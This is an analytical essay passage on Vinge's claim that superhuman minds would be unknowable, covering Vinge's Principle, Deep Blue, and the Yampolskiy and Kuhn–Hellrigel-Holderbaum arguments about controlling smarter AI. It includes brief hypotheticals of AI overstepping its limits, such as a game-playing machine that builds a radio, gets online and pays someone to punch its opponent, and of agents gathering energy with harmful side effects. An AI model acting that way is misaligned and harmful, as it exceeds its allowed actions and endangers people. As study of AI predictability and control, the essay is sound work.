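Other parts of Hanson's case are weaker. He said that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything explained to them in enough detail, and mentioned CYC, a system that stores common-sense knowledge as logical statements. But a program can store a statement about marriage or gravity without being able to do much with it. If humans could understand superhuman minds only in that sense, Vinge could agree and keep his thesis. The line between restricted and general systems also doesn't rule out a higher line that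 humans have not crossed.

### What Vinge conceded

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He gave some reasons for his intuition that it couldn't, but admitted that several relied on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly on analogies with distributed computer systems. He raised the possibility that more advanced technology would allow styles of cognition radically different from human ones, and Hanson granted this.

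Vinge attached a short essay from 1996 to show one form that unknowability might take. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so even the losers in their competition contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and split, and their knowledge often survives when they fail. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, that worked in a similar way. They could join into one very large mind to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size. He found this frightening because it undermines the idea of a persistent self.

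The essay arguably supports Hanson's view more than Vinge's. It describes a very alien mind, but readers can follow the description because Vinge bases it on bacteria and companies. They can't learn from it what such a mind would think about.

Sullivan thought much of this had already happened. Companies in Silicon Valley form, dissolve and recombine, and they make things too complicated for any one mind to grasp. Their chief executives are ordinary humans who base their decisions on an enormous amount of work by others. If companies count as superhuman minds, people already live among such minds without finding the world incomprehensible. However, each step of a company's thinking is small enough for some employee to follow. A strongly superhuman mind might take single steps that no human could follow, and the comparison with companies doesn't cover those.

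Vinge himself had moved towards a less dramatic picture over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a human's. Such a creature would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose unconscious coordinated vast amounts of information and passed the results to the conscious part. People might be able to talk with it quite easily, but it might be unable to explain where its best ideas came from, much as a person often can't explain a hunch. In that case it would be partly opaque to itself, as well as to less intelligent observers.

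Vinge ended up defending only the milder claim that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson replied on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. Hanson then moved on to timing. By this point the two men disagreed much less about comprehension than Vinge's phrase "opaque wall" had suggested.

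But Vinge never quite gave up the stronger claim. He said in 1998 that his intuition still supported it, and ten years later he told Orban that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He again gave the goldfish as his reason, but he didn't answer Hanson's point about abstraction.

### Whether the claim ends inquiry

Several participants cared less about whether the claim was true than about its effect on people who believed it. Sandberg complained that many discussions ended with someone saying that "we cannot predict anything" about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers who say "It is the Will of God" and stop asking questions. Hanson said that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse what might come afterwards, and he begged Vinge to rebuke those fans.

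Bostrom argued that anyone who believed the strong claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't predict the effects of their actions.

None of this shows that the strong claim is false, since a belief can be discouraging and correct. Eugene Leitl, answering Hanson in July 1998, thought trusting forecasts was the greater danger. He argued that people who believe they can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth wrongly suppose that they can plan their future sensibly. Leitl and Sandberg could both be right, because Leitl's warning applies to detailed long-range plans, while Sandberg was objecting to people who refused to ask any questions at all.

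Vinge neither rebuked his fans nor sided with them. He said he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". That is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, since speculation could save lives only if some of it were better than guesswork.

### Whose horizon is it?

The argument so far has assumed that humans stay as they are while other minds become smarter. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen, preferred to speak of a human "Concept Horizon" because the term implies an observer. People have different horizons and reach them at different points, and each horizon keeps moving as the person does. He thought that most people had already passed theirs, since nobody had a good model of how modern civilisation develops and most had never tried to build one. They would find a future full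 of smarter machines about as confusing as the present.

Michael Lorrey, who joined the open discussion, argued that a horizon would recede as people improved their own minds, so nobody would ever reach the singularity. Moravec had said something similar to Vinge in 1982, when they met at the conference where Vinge first used the word "singularity". Vinge recalled in 2008 that Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec said that the change would look smooth to someone taking part in it, and that he intended to "ride that curve".

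Vinge accepted much of this. If the transition took years, he told Orban, people would probably benefit from drugs, devices or other ways of improving their minds, and his claims about unintelligibility might become "a moot point". But he also described a hard takeoff lasting about a hundred hours, which would leave almost nobody time to make such improvements. Even a slow transition would leave some people out. Benford expected that most of humanity would not take part, so those who did would become impossible for the others to understand.

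Another problem is that a person enhanced enough to understand a smarter mind might no longer be the same person. If someone enlarged a goldfish's brain until it could follow the interview with Orban, it would be odd to say this proved that goldfish can understand interviews. Moravec's remark has the same difficulty if riding the curve changes a person that much. Vinge had raised this worry about identity in September 1998. Chislenko answered that people should give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes, which would let the enhanced person count as the same one. But that doesn't settle what unenhanced people could understand.

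### Closed minds and universal explainers

Philosophers have argued about the limits of human understanding without reference to Vinge. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the physicist David Deutsch hold the two positions most relevant to his claim.

In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn says that a kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property. Another kind of mind may still be able to grasp it. A monkey cannot form the concept of an electron, but humans can, and electrons are real either way. Human minds are also products of evolution, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be open to everything.

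He applies this to consciousness. He thinks the brain has some natural property that explains how it produces conscious experience, but that humans cannot grasp what it is. People can observe experience only through introspection, and the brain's tissue and signals only by examining the brain, and neither method lets them form the concept that would connect the two.

If McGinn is right, there is at least one explanation that humans can't understand and another kind of mind perhaps could. This would make Vinge's claim more plausible without proving it, because humans who couldn't understand one property of the brain might still understand nearly everything that superhuman engineers built. McGinn's comparison of humans with animals also faces much the same objection that Hanson made to the goldfish comparison. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys can't even understand questions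 about electrons, whereas humans do understand the questions that McGinn says they can't answer.

Deutsch takes nearly the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, who can understand anything that can be understood. He argues from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and so can a human with writing materials. If humans couldn't follow another mind's thoughts, they could only be short of speed or memory, and they can add both with technology. Deutsch regards the claim of a deeper barrier as close to an appeal to the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation.

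Sullivan had made a related complaint in a July 1998 message, which Hanson quoted and broadly agreed with. He objected that people use the Church–Turing thesis to argue that machines can think, then suppose that the resulting machine will do something the thesis rules out. The thesis says roughly that a simple kind of universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Sullivan's complaint would be a serious problem for anyone who expected superhuman minds to compute the uncomputable. Vinge did not expect this, and he told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to be able to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

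Deutsch's argument has a gap, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk can fill in a tax form correctly, line by line, without knowing what the tax is for. Universality guarantees that a patient human could work through a superhuman mind's program in the same way, but not that she would ever see why the program worked. For that, Deutsch needs the further claim that the ability to create explanations is also universal, and no theorem shows this.

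The historical record favours Deutsch to some extent. People have come to understand quantum theory and the interiors of stars, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. But the evidence is one-sided, because people can't list the concepts they are unable to form. Whether humans could in principle understand any mind therefore remains open, and a long run of scientific successes wouldn't settle it.

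### In principle and in a lifetime

Vinge's milder claim does not depend on that question, because a person has only a few decades and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Suppose a superhuman mind takes a million billion elementary steps to produce a design. A person who checked one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 million years. If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about 35 hours, but none of them would know from their own share why the design worked. Hanson is right that groups can do what individuals cannot, but a group can complete such a task without anyone understanding the result.

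People rarely need to retrace every step of a discovery to understand it. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof that a colleague can read in an afternoon. Understanding an idea depends on the length and shape of its best explanation, which may have little to do with how long the idea took to find. If superhuman ideas have short explanations in terms that people can learn, humans could understand many ideas that they would never have had themselves. Researchers have tried a small version of this by teaching chess grandmasters concepts taken from a machine that outplays them.

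Long explanations can also be manageable if they divide into parts that make sense on their own. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by reducing the problem to nearly two thousand cases, which a computer checked. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases proves the theorem, although nobody keeps them all in mind. An idea made of a thousand parts that only made sense together would be much harder to understand. Even with the idea written down, a reader could think about only a few parts at a time. Nobody knows how many superhuman ideas would be like that.

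Bostrom identified another kind of understanding, a sense of what experiences are like, that explanations might not provide. People might know that a future civilisation had filled the universe with pleasure, for example, and still have no sense of what its experiences were like. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to humans in this way as humans are to goldfish, but he thought people could still usefully predict many aspects of how they would think and behave.

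People could also fall behind because superhuman minds work too fast, even if every idea could be explained to them. Suppose that each major advance takes a specialist five years to learn, and that superhuman minds produce a better one every year. She could eventually understand any advance she chose, as Deutsch says, but by then it would be several advances behind the latest.

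## Why would a smarter agent's exact moves be unpredictable?

Writers on AI safety later drew a much narrower claim from Vinge's, about one agent's next action rather than the whole future, and named it Vinge's Principle. It holds that in a domain too complex for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match.

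AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* points out that the principle is supposed to hold even when the less intelligent agent knows what the more intelligent one wants. Kasparov knew that Deep Blue would try to win, but he couldn't predict from that where it would put its knight.

### Playing the predicted moves

Suppose a chess player claims that she can predict Deep Blue perfectly, without a computer of her own. The argument against her goes like this:

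1. If she is right, she can name Deep Blue's move in any position, in the time that the game allows.
2. She can then sit down against Deep Blue's opponents and play the moves she names.
3. Her games will match Deep Blue's move for move, so she will score as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue scores better than she can.
5. So there must be positions in which she cannot name its move.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* describes a weak chess player trying to guess Kasparov's next move. The weak player can only guess the best move he can find himself. That guess depends on his own skill rather than Kasparov's, so he would make the same one if a lesser grandmaster were playing.

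Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to Deep Blue's programmers. They could not have stored a move for every chess position, because there are far too many. Even with unlimited storage, they would have entered the moves they thought good, and the machine would have played no better than they did. To build a machine that could beat Kasparov, they had to give up knowing exactly what it would play.

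Deep Blue's team had prepared moves by hand for about 4,000 opening positions, so they could predict what it would play at the start of many games. This is consistent with the argument, which only requires prediction to fail in some positions.

Step 3 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the opponents respond to the moves on the board, whoever makes them. A grandmaster who plays differently against computers might not make the same moves against the woman. The second is that anyone who knows the right move can make it. That is true in chess, where moving a piece takes no skill, but a tennis fan can know where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. If a superhuman agent's advantage came partly from money, speed or access to a laboratory, people might predict its actions and still be unable to copy its success. The argument therefore works best when the agent's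 advantage comes entirely from making better choices.

### Why noughts and crosses is different

In noughts and crosses, step 4 is false. A perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, so the person already scores as well as the machine and the argument produces no contradiction. In *The Maths of Board Games*, the mathematician Hart (2023) explains that chess has grandmasters and noughts and crosses does not because chess is a much larger game. Players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 362,880 orders, while the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess allows about 10^120 different games.

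A domain is rich if it is too complex for its agents to find the best action every time. A useful test from AISafety.info is that any domain where people keep discovering better strategies must be rich. Richness also depends on who is playing. Noughts and crosses is rich for a small child. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that draughts is a draw with best play, and their program could play it without ever losing. Draughts is still rich for a person playing without a computer.

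Perfect players can still be unpredictable in simple domains, although people have one less reason to expect it there. All nine opening moves in noughts and crosses lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so nobody could predict a machine's first move just from knowing that it plays perfectly. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* obscures this by treating superhuman play and unpredictable play as the same thing.

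Some writers use "rich" more strictly. The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* adds a second condition, that the known rules don't let people easily rule out surprising events. Yudkowsky explains in *Logical game* that, by this standard, chess is not rich if the board and its rules are all that exists. Real-world chess is rich because a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him or move the pieces while he looks away. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing referees and sabotaging the cameras. AISafety.info counts a domain as rich if it meets either condition. This looser definition is enough for the argument about Deep Blue, since Deep Blue won on the board.

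The stricter sense matters for a different kind of mistake, overlooking some of the moves available to the agent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a machine playing noughts and crosses that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A person who knew the game perfectly would have wrongly predicted a draw, because she considered only moves on the board.

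### How many misses the argument guarantees

The argument about Deep Blue shows that prediction must fail in some positions, but not necessarily in most. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum number of failures needed to explain the difference in results.

Suppose the engine is deterministic, so it always makes the same move in the same position. It makes T moves in a game, and the player wrongly predicts a fraction e of them. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If she played her predictions, her games would be identical to the engine's until her first wrong prediction. She averages T × e wrong predictions per game, so at most a fraction T × e of games contain one, and in each of those games it can lower her score by at most one point. Her expected score would therefore be at most T × e below the engine's.

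Suppose the opponent is another engine of equal strength. The first engine scores 0.50 on average and the person scores 0.01, about what the Elo formula gives a player rated 800 points below her opponent. If each side makes 40 moves, then 40e must be at least the difference of 0.49, so e must be at least about 0.012, or one miss in 82 moves. The argument is therefore consistent with her predicting almost 99% of the engine's moves and still losing nearly every game.

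She must mispredict about one move every two games, however long the games are. Scores range from 0 to 1 per game, so even the largest possible gap in scores would guarantee only one misprediction per game on average. An engine could become much stronger without this argument proving that its moves had become any harder to predict.

Real miss rates are probably much higher, because the bound assumes that every miss loses a whole point. If a typical miss lost her a twentieth of a point, it would take about ten per game to explain her results. She might also often miss when the engine chooses between two equally good moves, and those misses wouldn't affect her score. We would have to measure how often people actually miss.

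Researchers in imitation learning, who train machines to copy an expert's actions, have studied almost the same problem. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a learner errs at a rate ε in situations the expert would meet, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) restates the theorem and criticises the usual training method for ignoring how a learner's mistakes change the situations it meets.

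Their bound has an extra factor of T because the learner can lose a point at every step, whereas a chess player can lose only one point in the whole game. With 40 steps and the error rate from the chess example, T²ε is 19.6 points out of a possible 40, the same 49%. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also traces the quadratic growth to settings where rewards add up at every step.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the reasoning. The chance that a learner makes its first error at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it never recovers, it loses the reward from every remaining step. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth, even when the expert is deterministic and the learner can interact with the environment.

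The 2010 paper also gives an example of a learner that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of 0.01225, the learner makes about half a mistake in 40 steps if it is always given the correct previous item, but about seven and a half, by the paper's formula, if it has to rely on its own previous answer. A chess player who plays the moves she predicts an engine would make has a similar problem after a wrong prediction. Her good record comes from positions that the engine reaches, and she may now be in one that it would have avoided.

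### Time limits and copies of the program

A commenter on Arbital's entry asked whether a person could run Deep Blue's calculations by hand on paper. In principle, she could. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so if she checked one position per second without sleeping, she would need about 1,140 years to work out a move that took Deep Blue three minutes. The commenter accepted that this was not feasible but thought the principle needed a time limit.

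Given enough time and paper, a person could exactly predict any deterministic program whose code and inputs she had, however intelligent the program was. Vinge's Principle is therefore a claim about what agents can do with the resources they have, not about what is impossible in principle. For a weakly superhuman mind, which is a human-like mind run faster, the principle may mean little more than that people can't work out its moves in time.

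A second computer running the same program would be a more practical predictor. Arbital allows for this, since it says only that the programmers can no longer predict the moves without machine aid. The copy doesn't refute the argument either, because a person who can consult a copy of Deep Blue can also use it to play as well as Deep Blue, so with its help she is no longer the weaker player.

Copies are less useful outside chess. A copy on identical hardware finishes no sooner than the original, so she needs a faster machine or an original that will wait. She also has to give the copy the same inputs, which is easy with a chess position, but an agent that trades on financial markets may react to news that hasn't come out yet. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that an AI system's outputs contain some randomness, so the same system can respond differently to the same input. A copy may therefore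 differ from the original even when everything else matches.

Running a copy of a dangerous agent is also a safety problem, because the copy is dangerous too. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, raise a similar worry about any system built to control a smarter AI. If the controller has to mirror the AI's structure, people may need to predict the controller as well. Running a copy in a sealed test environment could still show how the agent behaves, but only in that environment.

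### Recognising a move, or naming a kind of move

A player who fails to predict a move may still recognise that it is good when she sees it. The argument about Deep Blue doesn't mention this ability, but in chess it is closer to prediction than it seems. A typical middlegame position has 30 or 40 legal moves, so if she could reliably recognise the engine's choice on sight, she could check each move until she found it, and play as well as the engine. A weaker player must therefore sometimes fail to recognise the engine's moves too, at least until later play shows her what they were for.

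According to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, Go professionals thought that AlphaGo, a Go program built by the AI company DeepMind, was making mistakes because they expected a strong player to hold more visible territory early on. The program was trying to win rather than to build a visible lead.

When there are too many options to list, recognizing a good one can be much easier than coming up with it. For example, a proof that took years to find might take an afternoon to read. If superhuman ideas are often like this, people could judge many of them without being able to predict any.

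Some of a smarter agent's moves might depend on facts that people don't know. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they don't know the facts that make it work. They would recognise it as a solution if somebody built one and switched it on, but by then it would be too late to approve the plan.

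The player might also predict a class of moves instead of a single one. Suppose she could always name three moves, one of which was the engine's. If she picked among the three at random, she would match all 40 of the engine's moves only about once in 12 billion billion games. She could therefore have perfect shortlists and still play poorly, so Vinge's Principle doesn't rule out such shortlists. A good shortlist could be very useful to someone trying to guard against a smarter agent.

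Unpredictability is also different from cognitive uncontainability, the condition in which people can't imagine or search all of an agent's options. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move, including the one Deep Blue will play next, without being able to predict which one that is. Arbital treats unpredictable moves as a core reason to expect uncontainable agents, though people can be unable to predict a move without being unable to imagine it.

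### Yampolskiy's impossibility proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has presented a similar argument as a formal impossibility result. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. The proof supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof unchanged.

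This proof extends the argument about Deep Blue from chess to every decision a superintelligence might make, but it drops the conditions that made the original argument work. It doesn't mention time limits or machine aid, so a person with a copy of the program and a faster computer could satisfy its supposition without being any smarter. It also doesn't rule out a group of people who could predict together what none of them could predict alone. The word "consistently" matters a great deal too, because the chess example shows that a predictor can fall about 1% short of perfect consistency and still be hopelessly outplayed.

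Yampolskiy's proof allows prediction that is almost always right, though he concedes only that better-than-random prediction may be possible.

He separately appeals to theorems from computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. In discussing a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why such results are less threatening than they sound. The paper describes an AI that runs an arbitrary program and harms people if the program ever finishes. A method that could always tell whether such an AI was safe could also tell whether any program would finish, and Alan Turing's work showed that no method can do that.

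The same reasoning would show that no general method can check whether a program is a calculator. Engineers still make reliable calculators, because they only need to check the particular program they are building. Rice's theorem also applies equally to stupid and clever programs, so it can't explain why intelligence in particular would make an agent harder to predict. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the theorem still leaves a burden on AI developers, since a highly intelligent system could probably run any program, which a calculator can't.

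Yampolskiy also appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some complex programs do is to run them. If so, a predictor would have to run the program, as a copy does. But Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible physical processes are predictable when described coarsely enough.

He also proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something, and suggests as a rule of thumb that it grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Nothing in the proof supports this rule. A weak player who guesses the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster may be wrong about equally often with both.

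Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow either. A programmer who can't predict which legal move a chess program will make can still prove that it will never make an illegal one. Proving that an AI will never harm anyone would be enormously harder, and perhaps nobody will manage it, but being unable to predict the AI's exact moves doesn't make the proof impossible.

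Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a more original argument for pessimism, which doesn't depend on comparing the predictor's skill with the agent's. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates, and that a method for predicting whether an AI is safe would have to be simpler than the AI. A sufficiently intelligent AI could then run the method on itself and learn the result of its deliberation before deliberating, which contradicts the first assumption. They conclude that no such method exists.

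The argument's weak point is the step from knowing that a decision will be safe to knowing what it will be. The chess program could run the proof about illegal moves on itself before searching, but would still have to search to find its move. They also accept that the argument doesn't apply to probable predictions, since people can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

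## What can be predicted when the exact moves cannot?

A chess player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move may still be almost certain that it will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a smarter agent will do next but confident of the result. Vinge's Principle explains the uncertainty about the moves, but the confidence about the result needs a separate explanation, because people often predict an outcome by working out the steps that lead to it.

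*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor to a distant city who accepts a lift to the airport from a local friend. He can't predict which way she will turn at any junction, but before he gets into the car he is confident that they will reach the airport. His prediction would be the same if she lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. To make it, he needs to know that she wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it.

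### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that this kind of confidence doesn't come from forecasting the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its opponent has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that draws each move at random from her probabilities for Deep Blue's move in the same position. Her uncertainty about the next move is therefore the same for both players, at log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

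Things she calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time, so those forecasts are well calibrated, but calibration is a low standard. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about the same idea, *Expected Creative Surprises*, pointed out that if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a forecast of 50% for each side also counts as calibrated.

A better chess player would make sharper forecasts, and a RandomBlue built from those forecasts would play better. One commenter imagined building it from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves, and asked whether Kasparov could beat it. He probably could, because small chances of a bad move add up over a game. If a forecaster puts just 1% of her probability on disastrous moves in each position, RandomBlue has about a one in three chance of making at least one of them in 40 moves. Only perfect forecasts would make RandomBlue as strong as the player it imitates.

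### Logical omniscience

By the rules of probability, the opponent's beliefs about the two players contradict each other. The probability of a whole sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of each move, given the moves before it:

P(m₁, m₂, m₃, …) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

The moves determine who wins. So if she assigns the same probabilities to Deep Blue's moves as to RandomBlue's in every position, and would reply to both in the same way, she should give them the same chance of winning.

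A much smaller game shows why she doesn't. Suppose an expert chooses left or right twice, and only one of the four possible paths wins. The rules determine the winning path, but the calculation needed to find it is too long for the spectator. She is 99% sure that the expert has done it correctly. She has no idea which path wins, so she gives left and right 50% each at both choices. A player who chose at random with those probabilities would win 25% of the time.

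Suppose the spectator could do the calculation herself and found that the winning path was left, then right. If she still thought the expert had a 99% chance of winning, she would have to assign at least a 99% probability to his going left first. A player who picked moves at random according to her new forecasts would also win 99% of the time, so the contradiction would be gone.

This second spectator is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every consequence of what she believes. Real people can know all the rules of chess without knowing the best move, so they can reasonably be unsure of each move and sure of the result. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists this uncertainty about what follows from known facts as a research problem in its own right.

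Arbital says that beliefs about Deep Blue and RandomBlue can differ in this way only because people lack logical omniscience. That is right for chess, where both players can see everything relevant, but the visitor in the airport example could be a perfect logician and still not know the streets. Similarly, someone watching a woman open her own safe might think all ten digits equally likely in each position of its four-digit code, yet be sure she will open it because she knows the code. Random digits would work only once in 10,000 tries. A superhuman agent might both know more facts than an observer and work out more of their consequences.

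### When a surprise is bad news

If every move has a 5% probability, all moves are equally surprising. Real players expect some moves more than others, and what an unexpected move means depends on who made it.

Suppose Deep Blue's opponent thinks a rook sacrifice has only a 1% chance of winning. Suppose also that Deep Blue always plays the sacrifice when the sacrifice wins, and otherwise plays it one time in a thousand because of a bug. She should then expect to see it about 1.1% of the time. If Deep Blue plays it, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it wins from 1% to about 91%. RandomBlue would also play the sacrifice 1.1% of the time, but it would do so whether or not the move was any good. If RandomBlue plays it, she should still think the move is 99% likely to fail, and she should expect to win sooner than before.

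The surprise is bad news against Deep Blue because Deep Blue rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the move she expected. How much she should worry depends on how reliable she thinks its ratings are. Against a weaker player who would always play the sacrifice when it won, but would also play it by mistake one time in twenty when it didn't, the chance that the sacrifice wins rises to only about 17%.

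*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes a computer-generated position of this kind. White gives a check that leaves both rooks undefended. Black takes one, White answers with a quiet queen move into the corner, and Black takes the other. White's queen and bishop then have an unstoppable attack. A spectator who didn't know how strong White was would probably think the game was over when Black took the first rook.

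Kasparov drew a similar conclusion from a surprise in his 1997 match with Deep Blue. According to Nautilus, the machine did not move to a position that offered a decisive short-term advantage, and Kasparov later wrote that it was "showing a very human sense of danger". He was right to consider that the machine might have seen something, because a strong player's surprising choice is evidence that the choice is good. But it isn't evidence of how the player found it, so it doesn't support his claim about a human sense of danger.

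### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* were unimpressed by the airport example. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether this made gravity a genius.

Another commenter replied that the bounces are enough to predict the pinball's result. Someone who knows the probability that the ball will go left or right at each bumper can work out that it will reach the bottom. A pinball that bounced at random according to those probabilities would get there too. Replacing Deep Blue with RandomBlue, by contrast, changes who wins, because a chess player, unlike a falling pinball, chooses moves for the sake of the result.

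Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for weeks, but she can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. If she replaced the thermostat with a device that switched the heating on and off at random, using the probabilities she had forecast, the room would soon be too hot or too cold. Like Deep Blue, the thermostat reaches a predictable result by unpredictable steps, but it isn't clever. This pattern is therefore a sign that something is steering towards the result, but not that it is smarter than the observer.

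### How sure can anyone be of the result?

Chess players have a formula for this. Under the Elo system, if one player's rating is D points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, 400 points about 0.91, and 800 points about 0.99. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

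A spectator who knows that one player is rated 800 points higher than the other has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about who will win, ignoring draws, even though she may have 4.3 bits of uncertainty about the next move. She doesn't have to understand chess, because the ratings come entirely from the results of earlier games.

This helps answer a complaint in *The Futility of Intelligence*, that people can explain anything with the word "intelligence". If the only evidence that a machine is intelligent is that it won, saying that it won because it is intelligent explains nothing. An Elo rating avoids this problem because it comes from past games and predicts future ones, so a run of unexpected losses would show that the rating was wrong. But the first mind to exceed humans at everything would have no such record. People would have to infer its competence from narrower tests, or from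 how its makers built it.

The gap must also be large for the result to be predictable. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. The formula gives about that score for a player rated 58 points above the opponent. Six games are too few to measure the real gap, but if it was about that size, nobody could have been confident about the result of any single game. Nobody could reliably predict Deep Blue's moves either.

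According to Arbital, as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. The Elo formula supports the first claim. The second needn't be true, because a beginner who already gives all 20 possible moves equal odds can't become less sure.

Chess also makes prediction easy for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Everyone knows the program is trying to win, and it can act only by choosing legal moves. Arbital notes that even a novice knows it won't upset the board. Even in board games, a strong program can have weaknesses, and people have used a trick they learned to beat Go programs far stronger than themselves.

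The largest gap in these forecasts concerns side effects. How a chess program wins affects nothing off the board, but a driver could reach the airport by taking a quiet road or by driving through a crowd. According to an article on the website Mind Matters (2019), there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and most of them have bad side effects. An agent wouldn't necessarily take a bad path, since a careful driver would reject the route through the crowd. But the visitor has been relying on more than his friend's wish to reach the airport. He assumes that she also cares about pedestrians and about both of them arriving alive. Someone who knew only a superhuman agent's main goal would have no basis for similar assumptions.

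### When nobody knows the goal

Observers can sometimes infer an agent's goal from the effects of its past actions. If those effects share a short description, such as "White always wins", that may be the agent's goal, and observers can expect similar results in future. This works only if they have a record of the agent's past behaviour and its goal stays the same.

Arbital goes further, describing a case in which people find a giant alien machine and have no idea what it is for. If it contains metal pipes, they might guess that its designers wanted something hard that would keep its shape. If it contains superconducting cables, they might guess that these carry electricity efficiently between parts. They could recognise that the machine was designed without knowing what the electricity was ultimately for.

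The guess about the cables works because many different purposes require electricity. Arbital calls this instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals require the same means. As a result, an observer can be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims. Suppose she thinks an agent has one of 100 equally likely goals, 90 of which would require it to gather more energy. She can be only 1% sure of any particular goal but 90% sure that the agent will gather energy, if it is competent and nothing stops it.

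That last figure is only as reliable as her list of goals. An agent that wanted to finish one small task by the evening, with equipment it already had, would have little reason to gather more resources. The forecast also leaves out where the energy would come from and what the agent would damage to get it. Those details could matter far more to people living nearby than the agent's ultimate goal.

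Observers may also lack the facts that explain a part, like the people in the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner. An engineer in 1900, before anyone had discovered superconductivity, might have seen superconducting cables only as very cold wire.

Arbital says that people might be able to infer from such a machine that the aliens were superhumanly intelligent. Pipes and cables wouldn't be enough evidence, because human power stations have them too. Efficient pumps and joints wouldn't be enough either, because natural selection produces them without intelligence. To show that its designers were superhuman, the machine would have to do something that people could measure but not achieve themselves.

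### What physics and mathematics rule out

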